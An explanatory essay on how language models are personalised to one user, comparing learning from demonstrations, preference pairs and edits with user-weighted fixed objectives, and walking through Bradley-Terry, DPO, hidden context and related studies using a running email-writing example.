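# Steering AI models to a user's preferences from examples and context

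## What does it mean to specify preferences by example?

Personalising a language model means changing what it writes to suit one user. Developers normally tune a model towards answers that a broad pool of people liked, but any given user may have little in common with that pool. To adapt the model to her, developers can name a few objectives, such as helpfulness or brevity, and let her say how much each should count. They can also have the model infer what she wants from examples: texts she wrote, corrections she made, choices between two answers, and remarks in earlier conversations. Most research on learning from examples concerns test time, the period after training when the model is in use.

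Work email is a convenient example. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) also starts from it, because the right email depends on the writer's style, the task and whether the reader is a friend or a stranger. Suppose Ines, a project coordinator, wants a model to draft her emails. If someone asks her what makes an email sound right, she says "friendly but not gushing", which rules out very little. But she has six emails she likes: two chasing late invoices, one declining a meeting, one apologising for a delay, one thanking a colleague and one asking her manager for a decision.

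### What the user can supply

Ines's six emails are demonstrations, meaning texts that the user wrote or endorsed as examples of what she wants. The email that declines the meeting still counts as a demonstration if a colleague wrote it and Ines kept it because she admired it.

To create a preference pair, the model drafts two replies to a late supplier, Ines picks one, and the system records both drafts and which one she chose. Choosing takes her a few seconds but provides only one bit of information. Because the model wrote both drafts, she may have picked the less bad of two emails she would never send.

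With an edit, she deletes the draft's opening pleasantry, moves the request to the first line and sends the result. The system now has a text she rejected and a text she accepted, and can identify exactly how they differ. The parts she left unchanged are harder to interpret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) experiments with simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a person with set preferences. It compares a "strong" user, who corrects every violation of those preferences, with a "weak" one, who corrects only a sample of them each time. People in a hurry presumably resemble the weak user, so an unchanged sentence is poor evidence of approval.

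Earlier conversation is the least direct kind of evidence. Last week Ines complained that a draft was stiff, and she once mentioned that most of her suppliers read English as a second language. Neither remark is an example email, but both bear on how the next email should read. A user's evidence set is all such evidence, of any kind, that the model may use for that user.

Papers use the word "demonstration" differently. Shaikh and colleagues count edited drafts and well-liked past outputs as demonstrations, along with texts written from scratch. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, call preference pairs "preference demonstrations". The difference matters because a pair, unlike a demonstration on its own, includes an answer the user rejected.

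### From choices to a score

Most systems that use preference pairs train a reward model on them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer. Engineers usually build one from a language model by adding a final layer that converts the model's internal summary of the prompt and answer, a long list of numbers, into a single score.

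Nobody can observe the true reward, only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two by assuming that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose Ines's short draft to the supplier has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1. Since σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, we would expect her to pick the short draft roughly 73 times in 100. That probability would be 0.5 if the rewards were equal and about 0.95 if the short draft's reward were higher by 3. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged because only the difference matters, so a reward of 2 is good or bad only in comparison with another draft's reward.

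Training uses the same formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. For each choice, the developer computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The loss is 0.31 if Ines chose the short draft, which had the higher reward, and 1.31 if she chose the long one, in which case the adjustment is larger.

Developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the average will favor directness. In a Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. One person who chose direct answers 60% of the time would produce the same difference. The pooled data can't distinguish these cases because nobody recorded who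 made each choice or why. Unrecorded factors that affect a choice are called hidden context.

### From a score to a different model

A reward model only grades. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of making a language model write what the grader likes, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its three phases. Developers first fine-tune the language model, that is, train it further, on good answers to the kind of task at hand. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect human choices and fit a reward model to them. In the last phase they adjust the language model to maximise

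average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the model before this phase, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on. Without it, the language model can wander off into text that scores well for bad reasons, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them.

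Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement learning. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B to the same prompt, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

where π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the reference model. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, most forcefully where the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round.

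The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but with the reward replaced by β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)], which measures how much more probable the answer has become than it was before training. A model trained this way therefore defines an implicit reward, which several methods for learning from one person's examples use.

But neither procedure is practical for Ines alone as it stands, because she has only six emails. Shaikh and colleagues say RLHF needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and ordinary fine-tuning needs around a thousand samples.

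The alternative that takes less work is to leave the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, unchanged. Ines pastes the six emails into the prompt above her request, and the model writes something like a seventh, because training gave it a strong tendency to continue the patterns in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt holds a handful of examples. A reward model can work this way too. Hong and colleagues trained one that reads several preference pairs before it scores a new pair, so the same parameters give different scores depending on whose choices it reads first.

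### Naming the objectives instead

The main rival to all this is a set of fixed objective axes. The developer picks a list of objectives, obtains a reward model r_i for each, and defines the total reward of an answer as

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

The user expresses her priorities by setting the weights w_i, which are zero or more and add up to one. (These are different from the network's parameters, which engineers also call "weights".) The crude way to serve many users is to run a full RLHF training for every combination of weights that anyone might want, which soon requires too much compute.

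*Rewarded soups*, by Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), is an influential early method for avoiding repeated training. They fine-tuned one copy of the same model for each objective, then averaged the copies' parameters in proportions that follow the user's weights. Averaging two neural networks ordinarily gives nonsense, but copies that start from a shared pre-trained model stay close enough for the blend to behave like a compromise. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two reward models for summaries, the blends came close to the results of repeated training. Measured by shortfall from the ideal, where lower is better, they scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues also prove that some blend is optimal for the user, assuming that blending reaches every best trade-off and that the user's real reward is a weighted sum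 of the named ones. The proof does not cover cases where Ines cares about something that no reward model on the list measures.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a current version that does the same job with one model. It writes the weights into the prompt in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and the user's request. During training, the system draws a set of weights, generates an answer and rewards it by the weighted sum. An adversarial component keeps shifting the draws towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. In one example, the user asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals such as deer and ducks. With an even split, it adds advice on licences and local law, and with all the weight on harmlessness,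 it refuses to answer.

On that pair of objectives, MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours to train, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for eleven separate runs. It also covered a wider range of trade-offs than Rewarded Soups. Its lead was much less clear on summarisation. Without this training, the base model barely changed its answers when given the same percentages. But the base model was LLaMA-2-7B, which is small and three years old, so this result is weak evidence about how current assistants would respond to such a prompt.

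### What setting the weights requires

With fixed axes, Ines would not need to collect anything, and she could see what she had asked for and change it in a second. But she would need to know quite a lot to use them.

The user has to find what she cares about on the list and know how the system defines each entry, which may not match what the word means to her. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, "humor" is the output of a classifier, and the accompanying description is an instruction to be brief and casual and to ask quick clarifying questions or add playful asides. A user who turned up "humor" to get better jokes would mostly get shorter replies.

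Ines also needs to understand how the objectives are scaled. A curt draft might score 3 on brevity and 1 on warmth, while a kind one scores 1 and 2. Ines thinks warmth matters somewhat more, so she sets 40% brevity and 60% warmth. The curt draft gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 and the kind one gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, so the system prefers the curt draft. This happens because the brevity scores range more widely, and the kind draft comes out ahead only if warmth has more than two thirds of the weight. Ines couldn't have known this from the percentages alone. Lee and colleagues cite a similar, older finding from optimisation that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced outcomes.

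A weighted sum also requires the weights to stay the same across situations. The weights that suit a message about an overdue invoice are unlikely to suit an apology, so the user would need either several sets of weights or a rule for switching between them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) records a more basic objection: many philosophers who think there are several distinct values also deny that these can be traded off on a common scale, as a weighted sum requires.

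Giving examples is easier for Ines because she only has to recognise a good email when she sees one. The system then has the difficult task of inferring which features of her six emails she likes. All six may be short, but they may also all be addressed to people she has known for years. A model could fit these examples and still get her preferences wrong by using the same familiar tone in a first letter to a new client.

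### Three questions that are easy to run together

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the personalised reward as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the answer and u the user. A method then has to specify what the user provides, what the system infers from it to represent u, and where the system applies the result. These choices are largely independent, but the literature often sorts methods by a mixture of them. For example, the related-work discussion in *T-POP* (2025) groups some methods by the evidence they use (large datasets of diverse preferences), others by what the system infers (compact latent spaces), and others by where they act (on frozen models at inference time). A method that infers a latent vector from a few choices and applies it to a frozen model belongs in both the second and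 third groups. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) instead mainly distinguishes fine-tuning on each user's data from acting at inference time, which leaves open what the user had to provide.

The methods are easier to compare one question at a time. The last row of the table comes from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), which studies a writing assistant whose user has different preferences for different kinds of document.

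| Method | What the user gives | What the system infers | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (Rame and colleagues) | Weights, or a way to score sample outputs | Nothing, or the best blend | Model parameters |
| MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) | Weights | Nothing | Prompt, to a model trained to follow it |
| DITTO (Shaikh and colleagues) | Fewer than ten demonstrations | An implicit reward | Model parameters |
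| In-context reward model (Hong and colleagues) | Preference pairs | The probability that one answer beats another | Reward |
| *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* | Edits | A description of the preference in words | Prompt |

A method can also act during decoding, the step at which the model picks each next fragment of text, by changing the probabilities and leaving the prompt and parameters untouched. The first row also shows that axes and examples are not strict opposites. In Rame and colleagues' method, the system can try many blends and keep the one that scores best on sample outputs by the user's own reward. The objectives are then fixed, but the user never has to state a weight.

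Sorensen and colleagues call the general ability that all of these methods aim at steerable pluralism. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a prompt and any attribute from the set, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. They contrast this with presenting the whole range of reasonable answers at once, and with matching the spread of answers in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of steerable pluralism in which the target is one user's values.

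Ines's case is a slightly awkward fit because the attributes that Sorensen and colleagues have in mind are cultures, schools of thought and particular values, which all have names. Her taste in emails has no name, so the six emails themselves have to serve as the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can hide differences among the people it describes, and "writes like a project coordinator" would miss what is particular to Ines. Her case also changes how faithfulness can be tested. They suggest using human annotators or a reward model tuned to the attribute, but no annotator knows what Ines likes, and a reward model could learn it only from her.

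## Why not list the relevant attributes in advance?

Listing the relevant attributes in advance depends on three assumptions, and there is evidence against each. Ines's taste in emails has no name, so a developer might start with helpfulness and brevity, add warmth, formality, directness and twenty more, and look for weights that produce emails she would send. This works only if the list contains everything that affects her choices, she can increase one attribute without changing the others, and the priorities she states match what she rewards when she reads a draft.

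### What the list leaves out

Hidden context is the set of unrecorded factors behind a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) mentions facts that the person knows and the system doesn't (such as the date), differences between people, differences in the instructions raters followed, and errors of judgment. Ines, for example, might want a softer reminder than usual for one supplier because it covered for her mistake last month.

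Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who are low-income and −1 to the other 80%, who waste time reading it. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, even though 80% of users would choose to leave it out. A field for family income would solve this particular problem, but the developer would have to know beforehand that income mattered.

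Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a pooled reward model learns when such a field is missing. They proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning against another answer:

BC(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The paper's own formula divides by the total number of answers, which changes the values but not their order. The name comes from an old voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

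When training has minimized the Bradley-Terry loss, each answer's predicted overall share of wins matches its share in the data. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the answer that wins more often overall must get the higher reward, no matter who voted for it.

This can put the wrong answer first. Suppose the staff at Ines's company compare three reminders to a late supplier. Draft A is two blunt lines, B adds a greeting, and C adds a greeting and a paragraph of apology. Sixty percent of the staff rank them A, B, C. The other 40% can't stand a message without a greeting and rank them B, C, A.

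- A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, so its Borda count is 0.6.
- B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, which gives 0.7.
- C beats A in 40% and never beats B, which gives 0.2.

The pooled model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of the staff prefer A. If we fix A's reward at 0, the fitted rewards for B and C are about 0.31 and −1.24. The model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Without C in the comparison, the model would have ranked A first.

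Borda counting also rewards dishonesty, as voting theorists have long known. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and their favourite would win.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer's value, the pooled model still ranks answers by their average value. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects some answers more than others, as income does with the grant. In general, no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it gets, because a choice records which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

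### A spread of scores does not identify anyone

If the missing attribute can't be named, a system might at least detect that something is missing. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of scores in place of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean m and a spread s for each answer, and training fits them to the choices through

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

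where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A large spread suggests that people disagree about the answer for reasons the model can't see. In the three-draft case, A should get a wide spread, because it is the favourite of most of the staff and the last choice of the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Pooling the two sets hides which instruction each rater followed. With the mean-and-spread version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined, so the method did detect that information was missing.

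The distributions also helped with safety. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, reduced this to 13.4% when it compared answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

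But this does little to predict what Ines prefers. Suppose she joins the company and picks B over A. Anyone who knew about the two groups would conclude that she belongs to the 40% and also prefers C to A. Distributional preference learning can't support that inference. Its formula treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, so the model doesn't record that the people who dislike A are the same people who tolerate C.

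Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* and call what is lost "persistent annotator identity". They apply it to sequences of actions, such as a robot's path. With a separate distribution for each state, a path that favours the same group at every step can look identical to one that treats both groups fairly. They say this isn't an issue in the usual fine-tuning of language models, where the risk of an answer depends only on that answer's own distribution. That seems right for a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people would hate, but a system adapting to one person has to apply what it learned from her last choice to the next one.

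The proposed alternative is to keep a set of complete reward functions, each of which might be right for some group. The algorithm shuffles the recorded choices and goes through them in order. At each choice, it discards the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. It repeats this with new shuffles, making small random changes to the survivors between rounds. Different shuffles favour different groups, and nobody has to specify the number of groups or their members. A new user's examples could then be used to choose the reward function that suits her.

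### Axes that choices cannot fix

Even a complete list of attributes would not settle how to divide them up. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer and w is a list of weights. When the objectives are fixed in advance, φ holds the scores for named attributes, such as brevity and warmth, and w holds the user's weights.

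Now take any invertible matrix M, that is, any way of mixing the old attributes into the same number of new ones without losing information. Replace φ by Mφ and w by the inverse transpose of M times w. The reward becomes

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ = w·φ

which is what it was before. If every reward stays the same, so does every predicted choice. No quantity of choices, from one person or a million, can show which of the two sets of axes is the real one.

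For example, the curt draft from earlier scored 3 on brevity and 1 on warmth, and the kind draft scored 1 and 2. With weights of 0.4 on brevity and 0.6 on warmth, their rewards were 1.8 and 1.6. If a second developer keeps warmth but replaces brevity with "bluntness", defined as brevity minus warmth, the curt draft scores 2 on bluntness and 1 on warmth, and the kind draft scores −1 and 2. Weights of 0.4 on bluntness and 1 on warmth then give the same rewards as before.

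The weight on warmth has gone from 0.6 to 1, although neither the definition of warmth nor Ines's taste has changed. In the first system, adding warmth leaves brevity unchanged. In the second, it leaves bluntness unchanged, which is possible only if the email also gets shorter. The meaning of a weight on "warmth" therefore depends on what else is on the list. A developer can still fix that meaning by choosing one set of axes and defining each of them, but users' choices won't confirm that they think in those axes.

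Another practical question is whether steering can move a model along one axis without moving it along another. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested this in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, using the two axes of a well-known map of world cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. Both come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions for decades.

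They turned survey questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each. For example, a question about how important religion is in your life became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half of the dilemmas to find directions inside the model and the other half for testing. For each axis, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two options, then added that average to its activations while it answered, a method called activation steering.

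The entanglement ratio is the size of the unintended movement divided by the size of the intended one. If moving the model one unit towards self-expression also moves it half a unit on the other axis, the ratio is 0.5. With steering alone, the ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81 across three small open models. When the prompt also described a person from the target country, the ratio fell to between 0.53 and 0.74, though one model accounted for most of the improvement. Workplace dilemmas remained highly entangled in all three models.

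The two axes are also correlated in human survey data. Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 across countries and suggest that the models' entanglement mirrors a real dependency. This entanglement would help in imitating a typical Dane or a typical Mexican, since both coordinates ought to shift together, but it is an error for a person who is secular and cares little for self-expression. The correlation could also be quite different between individuals in the same country. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the axes better.

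### What people say they want and what they reward

Even if the axes are complete and separable, Ines has to set the weights, and she may be wrong about them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the public dataset PRISM to check how well people's stated priorities match their ratings.

The PRISM data were collected in late 2023 from crowdworkers in many countries. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and fluent, reflect their values, and present several viewpoints. They then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. Comparing one person's ratings of answers to the same prompt removes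 differences in how generously people rate and what they ask about.

Length had the strongest association with ratings, and the survey had not included it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got 5.56 more points, after adjusting for which model wrote it and for the other features. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, lists and headings with 1.93, and coherence with 1.58. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer points. Words of caution, meant to measure safety, made almost no difference. The median answer was only 57 words, though, and answer length was capped, so we can't assume people would reward extra length in the much longer answers that current assistants give.

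The planned test was whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more. The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attribute. They tried three ways:

| Measure of the attribute | Extra points, used alone | Extra points, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen to match the survey item (e.g. counting cautious phrases for safety) | 0.08 | 0.00 |
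| A mix of twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceive the attribute | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| How strong other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The numbers are averages over the seven attributes. Each is the number of extra rating points that a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute added when the person rating ranked that attribute one standard deviation higher among her priorities. The analysis found a clear link between priorities and ratings with the last measure, but no detectable link with the first. That clear link mostly vanished when the analysis paired each priority with the wrong attribute, so a general liking for good models can't explain it.

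This makes the gap between people's words and behaviour look less like self-deception. People who say they value factual answers do rate models higher when other people find those models factual. But the quality they have in mind is hard for a developer to count. Of the seven text features, only two had a clear link to the perception they were meant to capture, and people also found longer answers more factual. A slider labelled "factual" that adjusts the density of names and numbers might therefore miss what people meant, much as the "humor" setting in Lee and colleagues' system mostly shortens replies. The strength of the third measure is somewhat uncertain, because it averages many people's opinions and because models that people found strong on one attribute tended to be strong on the others too.

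People's concrete requests were a better guide to their preferences. Participants could leave comments after each conversation, and those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. This held even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably improve the prediction. The analysis was exploratory, and its rules for detecting requests caught only about a fifth of them, but it suggests that a concrete request such as "keep it under a hundred words" carries information that sliders for abstract qualities do not.

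Chen and colleagues also tested whether a system could ignore what people say and learn from their ratings instead. People did differ in stable ways, above all on length. The average weight on length was 0.23 (in standard deviations of a person's ratings), and the spread between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter answers. But six conversations were far too few to identify those people. Weights estimated from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02.

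Personal information barely improved prediction. A pooled model without it put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding stated priorities didn't help in any of the four ways tested. Adding person-specific weights, learned from the participant's other conversations, lowered the figure by a negligible 0.02 percentage points. Written comments were the most useful personal information, but they added only 0.13 points. A more flexible pooled model, also without personal information, gained 1.11 points.

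Person-specific weights did improve the predicted level of the ratings, reducing the squared error by 2.1 points. Both findings can hold because predicted ratings can become more accurate without changing order. If someone rates two answers 80 and 50, a prediction of 78 and 52 is closer than one of 70 and 60, but both put the same answer first. A system choosing which draft to show Ines needs only the order, so the better ratings wouldn't help it.

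This is good evidence that broad stated priorities are a poor substitute for examples of what someone likes. It also suggests caution about small sets of evidence, such as Ines's six emails. The participants, though, were crowdworkers talking to 2023 models about whatever came up, and their preferences may have been weaker than those of someone who writes the same kind of email every day.

### The case for fixed axes

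Despite these problems, a fixed list has advantages. The user doesn't have to provide examples, and she can see and change her settings at any time. A developer can also test each setting before release.

The most developed recent version uses values instead of styles. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as achievement, security, tradition and caring for others. According to the theory, people everywhere recognise these values but rank them differently. A 57-item questionnaire measures a person's ranking. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

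Their system applies only part of the profile to each request. A language model first gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the request. The system multiplies this by the person's score for the value, measured relative to her average, and keeps the two values with the highest products. For example, someone who asks about a promotion might score 1.0 on security and 0.6 on achievement. If achievement has a relevance of 1 and security has a relevance of 0.5, the products are 0.6 for achievement and 0.5 for security, so achievement ranks higher even though she cares more about security in general. The prompt names the two selected values and up to two relevant ones that she cares little about.

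Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored each answer by the rank correlation between the person's values and the values that another language model found in the text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 0.131 with no personal information and 0.133 when the prompt included the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. It got 0.292 with the full profile in the prompt and 0.372 with only the selected values. Further training for each value, combined with the selective prompt, raised this to 0.522. The four prompting conditions ranked in the same order on a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

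Choosing the relevant values for each request helps, which partly answers the objection that one set of weights can't suit every situation. Some of the gain may come from how the comparison was set up, since the full-profile prompt did not single out the values to play down and the scoring counted only the values that the system judged relevant. Human readers noticed a small difference, rating the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones.

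The method worked best for people who put care for others first and worst for those who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the model's default advice is cautious and kind. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they measured whether the advice was consistent with a profile, not whether people liked it. The PRISM results are a reason not to assume that one implies the other.

A shorter list may be enough for some purposes, because not every pair of objectives needs a setting. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied seven pairs, each consisting of helpfulness and one other quality. They used a version of DPO that learns from helpfulness choices and adds the other quality through a reward model, with a weight that sets the balance between the two. Before training, they took two measurements that need little compute. The first was the conflict rate, which is how often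 the two objectives favour different answers in the data. The second was whether the starting model's answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

On data with human ratings, these measurements predicted well whether training could improve two attributes at once. Ratings for helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both attributes whatever their relative weight. Ratings for helpfulness and concision disagreed on 77.4% of pairs, and no weight improved both attributes in the main experiment. A slider between helpfulness and correctness would offer users what Tsoi and Dönmez call "a false choice", since one model can improve on both.

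The same measurements failed on data that GPT-4 had rated. Honesty, truthfulness and following instructions all looked compatible with helpfulness, but no trained model improved both objectives in any pair. Much of the apparent conflict arose because the models had become extremely long-winded and repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Because the same reward model did all the scoring, they can't tell whether the answers got better or merely stopped triggering a bias against repetition.

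This somewhat weakens the idea that users can set fixed axes directly. A weight of 0.4 is a training setting, and the model's behaviour at that setting also depends on the data and on how it generates text. Each weight also needed its own training run. Blending two neighbouring models took little compute and filled the gaps between them, but the blend didn't reliably match a model trained at the intended weight. All of the results come from 7-billion-parameter models, with a single run per setting.

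### Learning the attributes or their weights

Some methods still use attributes but learn part of the system from data. The most cautious approach fixes the attributes' names and learns their weights. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 preset attributes. Nine concern communication, such as formality, sarcasm and empathy, and ten are values from an earlier version of Schwartz's theory.

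To teach small models to recognize each attribute, Li and colleagues had a large language model rewrite Reddit comments at different levels of one attribute, keeping the meaning and everything else as constant as possible. The small models then learned to tell which of two rewrites had more of it. In ordinary text, polite comments also tend to be formal, so a model trained on them might confuse the two qualities. Rewriting is meant to separate them, but it works only to the extent that the large model can change politeness without changing formality.

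A second stage learns how much each attribute counts in a given context by predicting which of two comments got more net votes. Across 45 Reddit communities, its average accuracy was 46.6% higher than that of GPT-4o, an older model that was prompted but not trained on the votes. The learned weights make intuitive sense. A forum for historians favours long answers, and one for stories about malicious compliance favours sarcasm. But the weights describe whole communities, so if a member of the historians' forum likes short answers, that preference is still hidden context. The system also has no name or weight for anything outside the 19 attributes, although it can pick up some of it by reading the comment itself.

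Luo and colleagues learn the axes too. They took about 550,000 preference pairs and represented each answer by the internal numbers φ that a reward model computes for it. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as its own small reward model.

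Some of the directions matched recognisable qualities. On a test of humour, the best of the top 100 directions agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model built on the same features. Picking the best of 100 after seeing the results inflates the score, especially as some tests had just over 80 examples. But random guessing would produce a best score of only about 65% under those conditions, so luck can't explain the result on humour.

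The directions don't correspond neatly to named attributes. The one that was best at humour also tied for best at user-friendliness, and another was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. We would expect this from the argument about M. Principal component analysis picks one set of axes from all the equivalent ones by requiring right angles and ordering by variance, which has nothing to do with how people think about their preferences. A different dataset or starting model would give different axes.

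For a new user, the system checks how well each direction predicts a few of her choices and gives the better predictors more weight. The directions don't need names because she never sees them, but this also means she can't inspect or correct them. Related methods, known as reward factorisation, learn the directions and the users' weights together. However, Luo and colleagues' method needs preference pairs from the new user, and Ines has only six emails and no rejected drafts to compare them with.

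## Is it enough to put the examples in the prompt?

Pasting Ines's six emails into the prompt is the simplest method. It needs no training, rejected drafts or list of attributes, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it works better.

### Examples as evidence about the writer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its input. Without examples, the draft reflects how the model writes emails for people in general. With the six emails e₁ to e₆ in the prompt, the draft also depends on them. An ideal statistician would handle that dependence in two steps:

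P(u | e₁, …, e₆) ∝ P(u) × P(e₁ | u) × … × P(e₆ | u)

P(draft | e₁, …, e₆) = sum over u of P(draft | u) × P(u | e₁, …, e₆)

Here u is a kind of writer. The first line is Bayes' rule, which makes a kind of writer more probable if that writer was likely to write these emails. The second line averages over the kinds of writer that remain plausible.

Suppose there are only two kinds of writer. Chatty writers open 80% of their emails with a pleasantry, brisk writers open 20% that way, and nine writers in ten are chatty. Before we see any of Ines's emails, the chance that her next one opens with a pleasantry is 74%. If none of her emails has one, each email multiplies the odds that she is brisk by four. The chance of a pleasantry in the next email drops to 62% after the first email, 42% after the second and 20% after the sixth.

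No language model does this sum explicitly, but a good one should behave roughly as if it did. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this ability in-context steerability in *Spectrum Tuning*. A steerable model starts with many possible sources for the text it has to produce, then uses the prompt to shift its probabilities by the right amount. They contrast this with capability elicitation, in which the examples only bring out something the model can already do. For example, three sample translations in a prompt show the model that it should translate, but the correct translation of the next sentence doesn't depend on who is asking. Their example of a task that needs steering is writing an email in a user's style.

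Six emails fit in any prompt, but ten years of sent mail may not. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists limited room and sensitivity to badly chosen examples as weaknesses of pasting examples into the prompt. For example, Ines's two invoice reminders are good evidence of how she would write a third. Her thank-you note is much weaker evidence, and if it is effusive, it could make the reminder too warm.

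The model may also copy the topic and miss the preference. Two of the six emails are about late invoices, and nothing in them shows that Ines likes the tone and that the topic is incidental. A model that continues the pattern could bring up payment terms in a message about a meeting. Adding emails on different subjects would help, but adding more on the same subject would not, because tone and topic would still occur together.

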